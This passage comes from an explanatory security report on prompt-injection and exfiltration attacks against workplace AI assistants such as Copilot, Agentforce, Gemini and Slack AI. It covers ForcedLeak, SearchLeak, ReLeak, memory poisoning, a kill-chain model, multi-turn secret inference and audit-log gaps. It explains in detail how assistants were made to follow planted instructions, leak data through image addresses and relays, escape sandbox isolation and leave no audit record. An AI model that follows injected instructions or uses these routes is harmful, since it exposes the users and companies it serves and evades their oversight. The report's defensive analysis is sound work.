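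An employee set off ForcedLeak by asking Agentforce to process incoming leads. As with the calendar, this request was bound to bring up the planted item, because the task was to read new submissions. Agentforce did the task but also followed the attacker's instructions, looking up sensitive information about leads in the CRM database and sending it out in an image address. The address used a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites, but the domain's registration had lapsed and anyone could buy it for as little as five dollars.

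The planted text was in the company's own database, among records employees had made, so treating only email as untrusted would not have stopped it.

Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak used a subset of EchoLeak's methods. In both attacks, the data left through an image from a permitted domain. ForcedLeak added an entry point that anyone on the internet could use.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and began to enforce its list of trusted addresses on Agentforce's output, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The company describes this as protection "after a successful prompt injection", which concedes that some injections will succeed. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 2025 separately announce that Agentforce would ask a person to confirm certain actions before taking them, such as cancelling an order or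 resetting a password. The notices give prompt injection as the reason but do not mention ForcedLeak. Confirmation helps against an agent that an attacker has turned to sabotage, but it would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the data left through an image and there was no action for anyone to approve.

### Changing what the assistant tells its user

An attacker can also benefit by changing the answer the employee reads, without extracting anything from the assistant. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (2026) describes emails that ended with instructions to Copilot. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot produced a normal one and then added a warning about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link for securing the account. The warning appeared to come from Microsoft. If the attacker hid the instructions, the email itself would look harmless.

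Permiso argues that this works better than ordinary phishing because employees have learned to distrust warnings in emails but have not been taught to distrust Copilot's summary panel. The argument is reasonable, but Permiso did not test it on employees.

Permiso tested Copilot in three places where an employee can get an email summary: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. The Outlook button detected a crude instruction and refused to summarise the email, but became less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but it followed the attacker's instructions in some mail programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to follow them. Permiso gives no counts, so these are impressions of relative strength. The differences still matter to a company, because an employee who thinks of all three as Copilot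 may respond to a refusal in one place by trying another.

In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot followed the email's instructions to look up recent Teams messages and put text from them in the attacker's link. If the employee clicked the link to "secure" the account, that text would be sent to the attacker. Permiso does not claim that theft is guaranteed, because the outcome depends on the employee's permissions and the company's other controls. Microsoft traced the problem partly to how some versions displayed answers and handled links. It fixed all the affected versions and catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-26133.

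Other assistants have had the same weakness. Permiso cites a demonstration by 0DIN in which hidden text in an email put a false security warning into a Gemini for Workspace summary. In PromptArmor's second test on Slack AI, an employee asked for a summary of one person's messages and received a phishing link.

Vendors can make such attacks harder by removing or blocking unknown links. But this would not stop a false alert that contained no link and instead gave a telephone number or told the employee to expect a call from the IT department.

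### Links that carry a prompt

In all these cases the attacker first had to place text where the assistant would find it. A link can instead deliver the text directly. Some assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so people can share links that open a new chat with the prompt already filled in. In parameter-to-prompt injection, an attacker writes the prompt, and the assistant runs it as soon as the victim opens the link.

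The attacker's words then appear where the user's own request would normally go, so a filter that checks retrieved emails and documents misses them. Training a model to put the user's wishes above instructions in retrieved content does not help either, and may make matters worse, because the attacker's words appear to come from the user.

Reprompt, an attack discovered by the security company Varonis, worked this way. The victim clicked once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so following the usual advice to check the domain before clicking would not have helped. The attack affected the consumer version of Copilot, not Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

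The attack was hard to investigate because further instructions arrived after the user clicked the link. Lahav (2026) explains in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that Copilot's ordinary ability to use the internet let the attacker's server send these instructions, each based on the previous answer. In a hypothetical case, the first answer might mention a forthcoming trip, and the server could then ask where the user was staying. Someone who inspected the original link would see the start of a conversation with a server, but not what the attacker meant to take, which the attacker might not yet have known.

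Reprompt alone is weak evidence of a risk to company data, because it worked on a product for private users. But SearchLeak also began with a click on a link, and it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Lahav's own discovery in Microsoft 365 Copilot was ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193), in which a malicious document led to an interactive channel into the victim's assistant.

### Instructions saved in memory

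Most injected instructions stop working when the conversation ends. However, some assistants save notes so that users don't have to repeat their preferences, and the software adds these notes to the context of later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an instruction saved among these notes.

Nassi and colleagues describe how this attack works on Gemini, which calls its notes "Saved Info". It starts with an ordinary indirect injection, such as an email or invitation that the user asks about. The planted text includes an instruction to save a note, and the model saves it with the same tool it would use if the user had asked. In their example, the note is an instruction to always recommend a certain investment. From then on, the attacker's instruction is present in new conversations, even unrelated ones. It may take effect at once or only when the user raises a relevant subject.

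Changing the password does not remove the note, because the note is stored in the victim's account and the attacker never had to log in to put it there. Deleting the original email does not help either, because the note works without it. The user has to find the note and delete it, but may have no reason to look for it.

An earlier blog post had already demonstrated this attack on Gemini's web application, so Nassi and colleagues did not carry it out. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) extended memory poisoning to the consumer version of Copilot, and companies have since tried to plant recommendations for their own products in assistants' memories.

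Nassi and colleagues score only one memory attack, which plants false information, and they rate its risk as low. That rating seems too low for memory poisoning in general. A saved instruction can do whatever a fresh one can, including anything they rate as critical, and it can take effect in every new conversation. If the assistant can read mail and load images, such an instruction could do more harm than bad investment advice.

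They also suggest barring the assistant from changing its saved notes once it has used a tool that brings in outside data. Unlike a classifier, this rule does not depend on recognising an attack. It would make the assistant somewhat less convenient, because an employee could no longer say "remember the delivery address in this email" and would have to type the address in a fresh conversation.

### The stages of an attack

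These attacks overlap in so many ways that a list of product names shows little of how they relate. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose ordering them by stage. "Promptware" is their and Nassi's word for prompts that behave like malware. A kill chain, a model from conventional security, divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues distinguish seven stages. The table's last column applies their definitions to attacks on workplace and consumer assistants.

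| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | Agentforce reads a ForcedLeak form submission |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions forbid | AgentFlayer's wording overcomes ChatGPT's reluctance to handle credentials |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out, for the attacker, what it can reach | Gemini searches for sensitive terms in GeminiJack |
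| Persistence | The text stays where the assistant will read it again | A false note in Saved Info |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions during the attack | Reprompt's server replies to Copilot's answers |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other applications or people | A calendar title starts a Zoom call |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Slack AI puts an API key in a link |

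In these attacks, reconnaissance comes after the break-in, not before it as in a conventional network intrusion. The assistant already has a search tool and the employee's access rights, so it can do the searching itself. That is how the Slack attacker could steal a key without knowing which private channel held it.

Brodt and colleagues want to move attention away from the first stage of an attack. Companies that think of prompt injection as a single event, like SQL injection, will focus on detecting it and neglect what comes after. An attack in several steps gives defenders several chances to stop it. For example, a company might fail to spot the calendar title but still stop the Zoom call by requiring the user to confirm it.

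They support the scheme with 36 prominent studies and incidents, and report that attacks went from three stages to five over three years. They give the number of attacks that crossed four or more stages as at least 21 in the abstract, but at least 15 in the introduction. They accept that attackers may skip or merge stages and that the boundaries are not always sharp, so the number of stages depends heavily on who is counting. GeminiJack's search, for instance, could count as reconnaissance or as the theft itself. The broad trend is easier to believe than the exact counts, if only because assistants gained memories, connectors and tools over the same period, which made attacks such as memory poisoning possible.

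The second stage, privilege escalation, fits workplace assistants least well. On an ordinary computer, it gives an intruder rights that the first foothold lacked. Jailbreaking a model changes which requests it will carry out, but Copilot already has the employee's rights. Many of these attacks also involved only everyday tasks that a model would not refuse, such as searching a mailbox or adding a link to an answer. Brodt and colleagues say that initial access may be enough in such cases.

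The comparison with malware also overstates how reliable these attacks are. A malicious program generally does the same thing each time it runs on the same system. Brodt and colleagues themselves classify promptware as non-deterministic. In Permiso's results, for example, the same kind of email produced a false alert in one part of Copilot and a refusal in another. A demonstration that works on video may fail on the next attempt, and reports on these attacks seldom give a success rate.

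Cleaning up is also different. Malware usually leaves a program that a scanner can recognise and remove, whereas a planted instruction may be a sentence in a calendar or customer record, which an attacker can reword endlessly. Vendors do have the advantage of being able to close a route for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But while removing malware and closing the hole it used restores a computer, an assistant's model may still follow the next planted instruction after its owner has deleted the first.

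## Other ways out: how data left after earlier exits were closed

An assistant that follows a planted instruction has not yet leaked anything, because the attacker cannot see the employee's screen. The attacker also needs a way to get the data out, which is the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta.

According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, Copilot and most similar products have a safeguard against submitting web forms or sending emails in ways that could leak data. Attackers instead put the data in links and images in the assistant's answer. When vendors restricted those too, researchers looked for other features that contact an outside server.

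### What can serve as an exit

In EchoLeak, the data left in the address of an image. Any feature that requests an address taken from the assistant's output can leak data in the same way, and office software has many such features. Browsers load the pictures in an answer, and chat programs that preview links have to fetch the page first. Document converters may fetch linked pictures, and security scanners may open links to check them for malware. These features, which do little harm while an employee chooses the addresses, become dangerous when a model writes the addresses on an outsider's instructions.

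Protecting one of these features does little to protect the others. Copilot's Content Security Policy (CSP) restricts the employee's browser but not a server that fetches the same address. A filter that removes links from a chat answer leaves links in a spreadsheet in place.

An exit does not need to carry much at a time. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT's connections to other applications, gave the model a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The model spelled out the stolen text by requesting them in order. A filter that looked for secrets inside web addresses would have found none, and a rule against writing new addresses would not have helped either. If the model can choose among k addresses, one request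 carries at most

log₂ k

bits of information. For 37 addresses (26 letters, 10 digits and a space) that is about 5.2 bits. This is slow, but a six-digit security code takes only six requests. Even two addresses would be enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company is planning redundancies. To close such an exit completely, a vendor has to control which servers the assistant's output can reach, whatever the addresses contain. Microsoft already did this for images in Copilot, and SearchLeak got around it.

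### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Varonis, a security company, disclosed the attack on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-42824). The attack worked only by combining three weaknesses.

The attack started with parameter-to-prompt injection, the prompt-in-a-link method that Varonis had already used in Reprompt. The researchers were surprised that it also worked on the business version of Copilot, which is supposed to have stronger protections. Copilot's search page does less than its chat page and mainly finds things in the employee's mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive, but an attacker needs little more than that to steal data.

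Because the attack started from a link, the attacker also avoided the least certain part of EchoLeak, which was getting Copilot's search to select a planted email. The attacker did have to persuade someone to click the link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, as in Reprompt.

In a hypothetical example of how the rest worked, an attacker has an employee's password for a payments website, but the site also asks for a security code, which it emails to the employee.

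1. The attacker tries to log in. The site sends the employee an email with the subject "Your security code 305816".
2. The employee clicks a link that the attacker has sent, perhaps in a chat message. Copilot's search page opens and runs the prompt in the link.
3. Copilot searches the mailbox, finds the email and starts to write an answer. The answer includes an image whose address contains the subject line.
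4. The employee's browser requests the image from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which Copilot's CSP allows.
5. Bing's server reads a second address inside the first and requests it. That address belongs to the attacker.
6. The attacker's server records the request, and the log now contains "Your_security_code_305816".

The employee might briefly see Copilot working, then an odd answer. A real attacker would have to time the link well, because such codes usually expire within minutes.

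In its demonstration, Varonis took the title of one email. It also lists salary details, earnings reports and acquisition plans among the things an attacker could steal. This is plausible because Copilot's search can reach them, but browsers and servers limit the length of a web address, so an attacker would have to send a long report in many pieces or as a summary.

#### The streaming race

Microsoft had foreseen that an answer might contain a dangerous image, so it wrapped Copilot's output in a marker for computer code. The marker makes a browser show the contents as plain text, so an image appears as a line of code and does not load.

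Copilot streams its answers, displaying the words as the model produces them, but Microsoft's software added the wrapper only once the answer was complete. Until then, the browser treated the unfinished answer as a normal web page and loaded any image in it.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Here the data escaped if

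t(image request) < t(wrapper)

where each t is the time since the answer began. Suppose that the model finishes writing the image address after two seconds and the whole answer after six. The browser requests the image almost at once, nearly four seconds before the wrapper arrives. The wrapper then does its job and leaves harmless text on the screen. Anyone who tested the safeguard by inspecting finished answers would have concluded that it worked.

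Reprompt had exploited a similar gap. According to The Hacker News, the consumer Copilot's safeguards against data leaks covered only the first request. In both cases Microsoft had a suitable check but applied it to too little of the conversation.

Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of an answer as the browser displays it. This is harder than checking a finished answer, because the meaning of a piece may depend on the next few characters. A vendor could instead check the whole answer before showing it, but employees would then wait longer for every reply.

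#### Bing as a relay

The image request still had to get past the CSP, which would have blocked a request to the attacker's own server. Varonis got around this with a Bing feature that looks up a picture from its web address. Bing's server has to fetch the picture to analyse it, and the CSP does not cover that request.

This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), which EchoLeak also used, through Microsoft Teams. Attackers traditionally use SSRF to get into a private network. A company's web server can often contact internal machines that outsiders cannot, so an attacker who controls the server's requests can reach those machines. EchoLeak and SearchLeak instead used SSRF to get data out. The browser could contact only approved sites, so the attacks relied on Microsoft's server to contact the rest of the internet on its behalf.

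A common protection against SSRF is to stop a server from fetching internal addresses. This would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's address was on the public internet, like most pictures that people look up with Bing. Bing could not block all public addresses without disabling the feature, so Microsoft had to stop Copilot's page from calling it.

Copilot's CSP allowed images from every Bing subdomain, which covered every service on the domain, including any that Microsoft might add later. Varonis advises security teams to check CSP allowlists for any domain that fetches user-supplied URLs.

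A customer had little chance of noticing the theft on its own network, because the employee's browser contacted Microsoft and Bing, as it normally might, and Microsoft's servers sent the request to the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to watch for Copilot search links with unusual contents and for abnormal connections to Bing's image services. The links are the better clue because they contain the attacker's prompt, but a company needs logs of full web addresses to read them, since a list of visited domains would show only Microsoft's.

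#### A disputed severity rating

SearchLeak's three severity ratings seem to contradict each other. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. On the CVSS scale, 6.5 is medium and 7.5 is high.

According to The Next Web, the "critical" label comes from Microsoft's own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the label to Varonis, but Varonis and the other two outlets attribute it to Microsoft.

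The two CVSS scores differ because Microsoft counted the victim's click as user interaction and the database did not, as Expert Insights explains. The arithmetic bears this out. For a flaw that anyone can exploit easily over a network without an account, and that exposes data without altering it, version 3.1 of the CVSS formula reduces to approximately

score = 3.60 + 4.57 × U

rounded up to one decimal place. U is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act. The results are 7.5 and 6.5, exactly the two published scores.

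Microsoft is right that the attack could not start without a click. The database gave SearchLeak the same score as EchoLeak, which needed no click. But Microsoft's score still seems low. For EchoLeak, Microsoft treated the damage as spreading beyond the component that contained the flaw. If it had done the same for SearchLeak and changed nothing else, the formula would have given 7.4. SearchLeak took mail and files through a flaw in a search page, so its damage seems no more contained than EchoLeak's.

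### ReLeak

The researchers who found EchoLeak were at Aim Security in June 2025. Cato Networks bought Aim Security that September, and on 3 December 2026 Cato's research team, Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains found a year after EchoLeak.

All three chains began as EchoLeak did but differed in how the data left. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions, and Copilot followed them when it processed the email as part of an ordinary request. The employee did not have to open the message, click anything or approve an action, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft's XPIA classifier, the filter for injected instructions, again failed to stop the attack.

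#### Images again

In one attack chain (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image, and a Microsoft service passed the image request on to the attacker's server. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* identify the service as Bing, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, names Teams.

The relay was more likely Bing than Teams, because the more detailed accounts agree on Bing. Either would be awkward for Microsoft, since SearchLeak had already used Bing as a relay and EchoLeak had used Teams. According to Punto Informatico, Cato's researchers reported their findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026. If the relay was Bing, it was therefore still usable some weeks after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak.

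The earlier repair may still have worked. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing the search link or the streaming race, which would have left the Bing weakness open to other attackers. Varonis does not say which of the three Microsoft fixed. Alternatively, Microsoft may have closed the Bing feature that Varonis used, and Cato may have found another.

#### Generated files

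A second chain (CVE-2026-124132) used Copilot's ability to create documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put confidential data into a link and saved a new file containing that link to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background services then processed the file and opened the link, which sent the data to the attacker. Cato's researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, which suggests that the fault was in services that handle all four formats rather than in any one program.

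EchoLeak and SearchLeak both relied on the employee's browser to make the first request. In this attack, the link was in a saved file and the browser made no request, so link redaction, the CSP and the code wrapper did not apply.

Closing the conversation did not help either, because the services could open the link after the chat had ended. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* reports a delay of one to eight minutes in Cato's tests, with the file still unopened. Pravda.ru is a general news site and not a strong source for technical detail, but one would expect such a delay from software that processes new files in a queue.

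The attack chain also shows a problem with asking users for approval. Microsoft's rule requires approval for actions that could send content outside the company, yet the victim approved nothing, possibly because saving a draft in the employee's own storage did not seem to send anything. A different service sent the content later, when no employee was there to ask. An approval rule therefore has to consider what other software will do with a file as well as what the assistant does.

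The attack had a disadvantage for the thief because the generated file stays in the employee's storage until someone deletes it, whereas an image in a chat answer may leave little behind. An investigator who knew what to look for could find the link in the file and read the stolen data it contains.

#### The code interpreter

The remaining chain (CVE-2026-78501) got past the network isolation of Copilot's code interpreter, a closed environment for running programs the model writes, and sent data directly to an outside server.

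Punto Informatico notes that Microsoft's documentation had said this environment blocked outgoing traffic. A company that relied on the documentation when it assessed Copilot would have ruled out this exit. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 8.6 (high). When Infosecurity Magazine covered the attacks, this was the only one of the three flaws with a full public record. The other two CVE numbers were listed as "reserved", meaning their details had not yet appeared in the catalogue.

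Cato's researchers showed that each of the three chains worked separately but did not run them all in one attack. Even so, a defender has to close every exit, because an attacker with several independent ones can try another when one fails.

### How the prompts got through

Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. This kind of search suits automation because success is easy to measure by checking whether the data reached the test server. An agent can discard failed prompts, vary promising ones and repeat the process far more often than a person would. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 variants, a researcher who writes ten emails by hand will probably conclude that it works, but an agent that tries several hundred will probably find a way through.

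According to Punto Informatico, Copilot did not carry out direct orders in an email but could be tricked into following instructions worded like legitimate requests. Fadilpašić describes the successful wording as a "business requirement".

Instructions disguised as business requirements probably work because they look like ordinary office mail, which a classifier cannot block wholesale, and because the model is less likely to treat them as conflicting with the employee's request. A direct order to send data to a stranger competes with that request, whereas a requirement about the format of an answer seems to be part of fulfilling it well. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's role more from its style than from its label. Such instructions also resemble the EchoLeak email, which Ravia and his team addressed to a human colleague. Much the same disguise still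 worked a year and a half after they found EchoLeak.

For CoSnitch, its later-published attack on the consumer version of Copilot, Varonis questioned the assistant about its own restrictions, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* recounts. Whenever Copilot refused a request, it explained why, and the researchers asked about the explanation. They eventually learned how to make a link that ran a prompt as soon as someone clicked it. Language models' descriptions of themselves are often wrong, so an attacker still has to test them. But refusals that give reasons can save the attacker some guessing, and removing the reasons makes the product less helpful to honest users.

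### What Microsoft repaired and what recurred

Microsoft repaired every flaw described here, and none of the sources reports that an original attack still works. But later attacks repeated three steps from EchoLeak: the model followed instructions in an outsider's text, it copied private data into a web address, and a service that Microsoft trusted requested that address. In ReLeak's code interpreter chain, however, the program sent the data directly.

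Attacks also kept using prompts in links. Reprompt and CoSnitch used them against the consumer version of Copilot, and SearchLeak used them against the business version. Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025, six months before Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, so it already knew that a link could run a prompt in one of its assistants.

Some of the exits were new. The streaming race was a fault in the order of two steps, and the generated files and the code interpreter were features that took Copilot beyond answering questions. Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, though Cato sells protection for AI products and has an interest in that conclusion. Finding three ReLeak chains in one summer may also reflect how quickly AI agents can search, and does not show that Copilot had more flaws than before. The fact that such attacks recurred is stronger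 evidence for the researchers' view than the number found, because a classifier that reliably recognised planted instructions would have stopped all three chains, whichever exit they used.

| Attack | Entry | Exit | Trusted service misused | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image address in the answer | Teams; SharePoint in another version | Asked Copilot an ordinary question |
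| SearchLeak | Prompt in a link | Image address, requested before the answer was complete | Bing | Clicked the link |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Image address in the answer | Bing, or Teams according to Fadilpašić | Made an ordinary request |
| ReLeak, generated file | Email | Link in a saved document | Background services that process files | Made an ordinary request |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Email | Request sent by a program | Copilot's own code interpreter | Made an ordinary request |

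## Abuse of the access that assistants and their connectors hold

The attacks described so far made an assistant follow instructions from someone other than its user. An assistant that follows only its user's instructions can still expose company data, because it searches with broad access rights and its suppliers store the credentials that grant this access. Most of the cases below involved no prompt injection. Among them, injection matters only where a connector brings a stranger's text and private data into the same conversation.

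### Files that too many employees can open

Copilot searches only what the user has permission to see, but those permissions are often too broad. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when deploying Copilot, and elsewhere blames overlapping permissions and "years of content governance debt". Overly broad permissions did little harm when employees had to know where a file was to open it.

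In a hypothetical example, an HR manager saves a spreadsheet called "Comp review" to a SharePoint site. Only six people need the file, but the site is open to all 3,000 staff because it also holds the holiday policy. For four years nobody outside HR opens the spreadsheet. An employee who does a keyword search for "salary" finds pages about payroll dates and pensions but not the spreadsheet, because its columns are labelled "comp", "band" and "base".

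Then the company switches on Copilot, and an employee asks what senior engineers usually earn there. Search by meaning finds the spreadsheet because a passage with job titles next to amounts of money has an embedding close to the question's, even though the two share few words. The software confirms that the employee may open the file and adds the passage to the context. Copilot answers with the pay band and perhaps a few names, although nobody attacked the system and every component worked as designed.

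The same question is more dangerous from an employee who is about to join a competitor, or from an intruder with a stolen password. Such a person once had to browse folders and guess at file names. Now they can ask the assistant which documents mention passwords or a planned acquisition. The account already has permission to read those documents, so they don't need to plant a message as the attacker in the Slack AI case did.

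Companies that sell permission scanners publish large counts of exposed files, but these counts deserve caution. Some count every file that all staff can open, which includes documents meant for everyone, such as the holiday policy. Others count only "sensitive" files, so the total depends on how the scanner identifies them. Neither figure shows whether anyone opened a file they shouldn't have.

The lasting remedy is to narrow permissions and, as Microsoft also advises, remove inactive sites and outdated content. That can take a long time in a company with thousands of sites, so Microsoft offers two quicker measures, which Collab365's *Microsoft ties SharePoint cleanup tools to Copilot and agent readiness* summarises. Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from Copilot and organisation-wide search but does not change its permissions. In the example, Copilot would stop quoting the spreadsheet,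 but an employee with its address could still open it. Restricted Access Control limits a site to named groups, even where old links or permissions remain. This would protect the spreadsheet properly but also lock most staff out of the holiday policy.

Hiding a site is meant to be temporary, and on sites with more than 500,000 items it can take over a week to apply fully. A company that finds an exposed salary file may therefore need to fix that file's permissions by hand.

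### Secrets pieced together from harmless questions

Some companies may want an assistant to use a confidential document without revealing it, so they instruct the model to keep it secret. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) simulated an attack on this arrangement in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*. Their imaginary company had an assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with access to a SharePoint library and an email archive. Its system instructions forbade disclosure, and a classifier looked for prompt injection. The attacker could ask the assistant questions but had no clearance for the document. The assistant refused a direct request for it, so the attacker asked a series of smaller questions, none of which looked like a request for the secret.

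One of their examples is a nine-digit project code. If every code is equally likely, the attacker's initial uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9 bits

If each answer reveals at most b bits, the number of questions T must satisfy

T ≥ H / b

for the attacker to be certain of the code. An honest yes or no reveals at most one bit, so the attacker needs about 30 questions. A simple way to proceed is to take one digit at a time and keep halving the possibilities, starting with whether the digit is five or higher. That takes three or four questions per digit, so about 31 on average for the whole code and never more than 36. When the assistant refuses, the attacker rewords the question as something theoretical, such as whether a high first digit would cause a sorting problem. Refusals can also leak information, if the assistant declines only when a guess comes close.

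Balashov and colleagues report that an attacker could recover an n-bit secret with about n yes-or-no questions and a success rate above 99 per cent. In another case, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90 per cent accuracy in 20 turns. Yes-or-no answers could not have revealed that much. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 500 words contain over 2,000 bits, and each answer must have revealed more than 100 on average. The assistant was probably revealing whole phrases. One method the paper describes is to give the model a sentence with a missing word and ask it to fill the gap. A model can do this without having seen the document, so the attacker also needs a way to tell leaked words from guesses.

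A filter that examines one message at a time finds little to flag in these attacks. Balashov and colleagues therefore built a detector that looks at the whole conversation, including how unusual the questions are and how closely each one follows from the last. It caught 90 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and 75 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. A simpler detector based on keywords and refusals caught 60 and 40 per cent at the same rates. Even the better detector would be hard to use in practice, because in a company with 10,000 conversations a day, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means flagging about 500 innocent employees every day.

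Of 50 new attacks, 30 succeeded. The researchers also trained the model on those 30. It then resisted 25 of them, but some new variants still succeeded.

These figures are weak evidence. Balashov and colleagues do not name the model behind the assistant, and their paper refers to an evaluation section and an appendix that it does not contain. The detector's success rate at 5 per cent false alarms is 96 per cent in the introduction but 75 per cent in the results, and the paper does not explain the difference. The calculation for the nine-digit code does not depend on the experiments, but it holds only if the assistant keeps giving truthful answers.

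The attack also depends on the model having information that the user is not allowed to read. Copilot's permission check should prevent this. The risk is greater with a company chatbot that runs every user's searches through one account with broad access, or with a model trained on the company's confidential documents. In both cases, the only barrier is the model's refusal to disclose the information. It is safer to keep a document out of the context when the user has no right to read it, because 30 questions cannot extract the contents of a file that the model never received.

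### A confidentiality label that Copilot ignored

A company can give an email or document a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that forbids Copilot from processing anything with that label. The policy is useful because an employee may be allowed to read a message that the company doesn't want an AI tool to process.

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which the policy worked. The author sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

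In early 2026 the policy failed for two mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Copilot picked up labelled messages in them because of what Microsoft's advisory called a "code issue". Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February and was still rolling out a fix a week later. The test with Project Bunny took place after the fix had reached the author's organisation, so it confirms the fix but doesn't show how the fault behaved.

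Anyone who writes confidential mail has copies in Sent Items. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the exposed messages presumably included whole threads, including the incoming mail that an employee had answered.

Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", according to TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*. This addresses the worry that one employee could read another's mail, but not the concern of a company that had used the policy to keep certain messages out of Copilot altogether. An attack like EchoLeak could also have reached a labelled email that wrongly entered the context, though no source reports that anybody combined such an attack with the fault.

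Office 365 for IT Pros asks how Microsoft tests such software, since looking in Sent Items seems an obvious check, and whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change. A company can do part of this testing itself by putting a harmless labelled message in every folder and asking Copilot about each one after any major update. The setting that keeps external email away from Copilot is also a DLP policy, so a company that relies on it to guard against injection has reason to test it in the same way.

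### An audit log with missing entries

If prevention fails, a company needs a record of what the assistant read. Microsoft says its audit system automatically logs employees' use of Copilot wherever auditing is on. In the summer of 2025 the log was incomplete, and an employee could cause gaps in it with a single sentence.

On 4 July, Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, noticed that some entries were missing from Copilot's audit log. He recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he was trying to generate log entries for a product he was testing. Normally, when Copilot summarised a file, the log named the file. When he asked for a summary without a link to the file, Copilot gave him one, but the log did not record the access. This suggests that the log depended on the sources shown in the answer rather than on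 the files Copilot had opened, though Microsoft has published no explanation.

An employee planning to take files to a competitor could have used this deliberately. It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it, so some ordinary logs from the period probably have gaps.

Copilot's behaviour changed within a week of Korman's report, and Microsoft told him to expect the full fix on 17 August. The company rated the flaw "important" but assigned no CVE number, reasoning that customers had nothing to install, and said it did not plan to tell them about it. Customers still had reason to know, because the old logs remained wrong after the fix, and hospitals, for example, may have to rely on them to show who had seen a patient's data. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

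If Bargury's date is right, the logging gap existed throughout the months in which EchoLeak worked. The EchoLeak email told Copilot never to refer to it, much as Korman's instruction did. Korman's tests used files, not emails, and nobody has shown that an EchoLeak attack would have gone unlogged. Still, the gap is another reason to treat the absence of known victims as weak evidence that there were none.

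Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent check after the repair. The author asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it, and the log now listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. A log should record these files whether or not the answer cites them. The software that fetches a file should therefore write the entry, because an employee's or attacker's wording can change what the answer includes.

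Complete logs also carry a legal risk. The same article reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that lawyers in a dispute could demand every file Copilot accessed, even briefly.

### Stolen keys to connected applications

A connector has to reach an employee's mail or a company's customer records when nobody is there to log in. Most services allow this through OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access without the employee's password, which would open the whole account.

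Suppose an employee connects an AI writing tool to Google Workspace. Google asks her to log in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and shows her what the tool wants to do, such as read her mail. If she agrees, Google issues two tokens, which are long strings of characters. The access token lets the tool reach the permitted data for a short time. The refresh token lets it obtain new access tokens without asking her again. Agarwal explains that the tool stores both on its own servers so that it can make requests to Google on her behalf.

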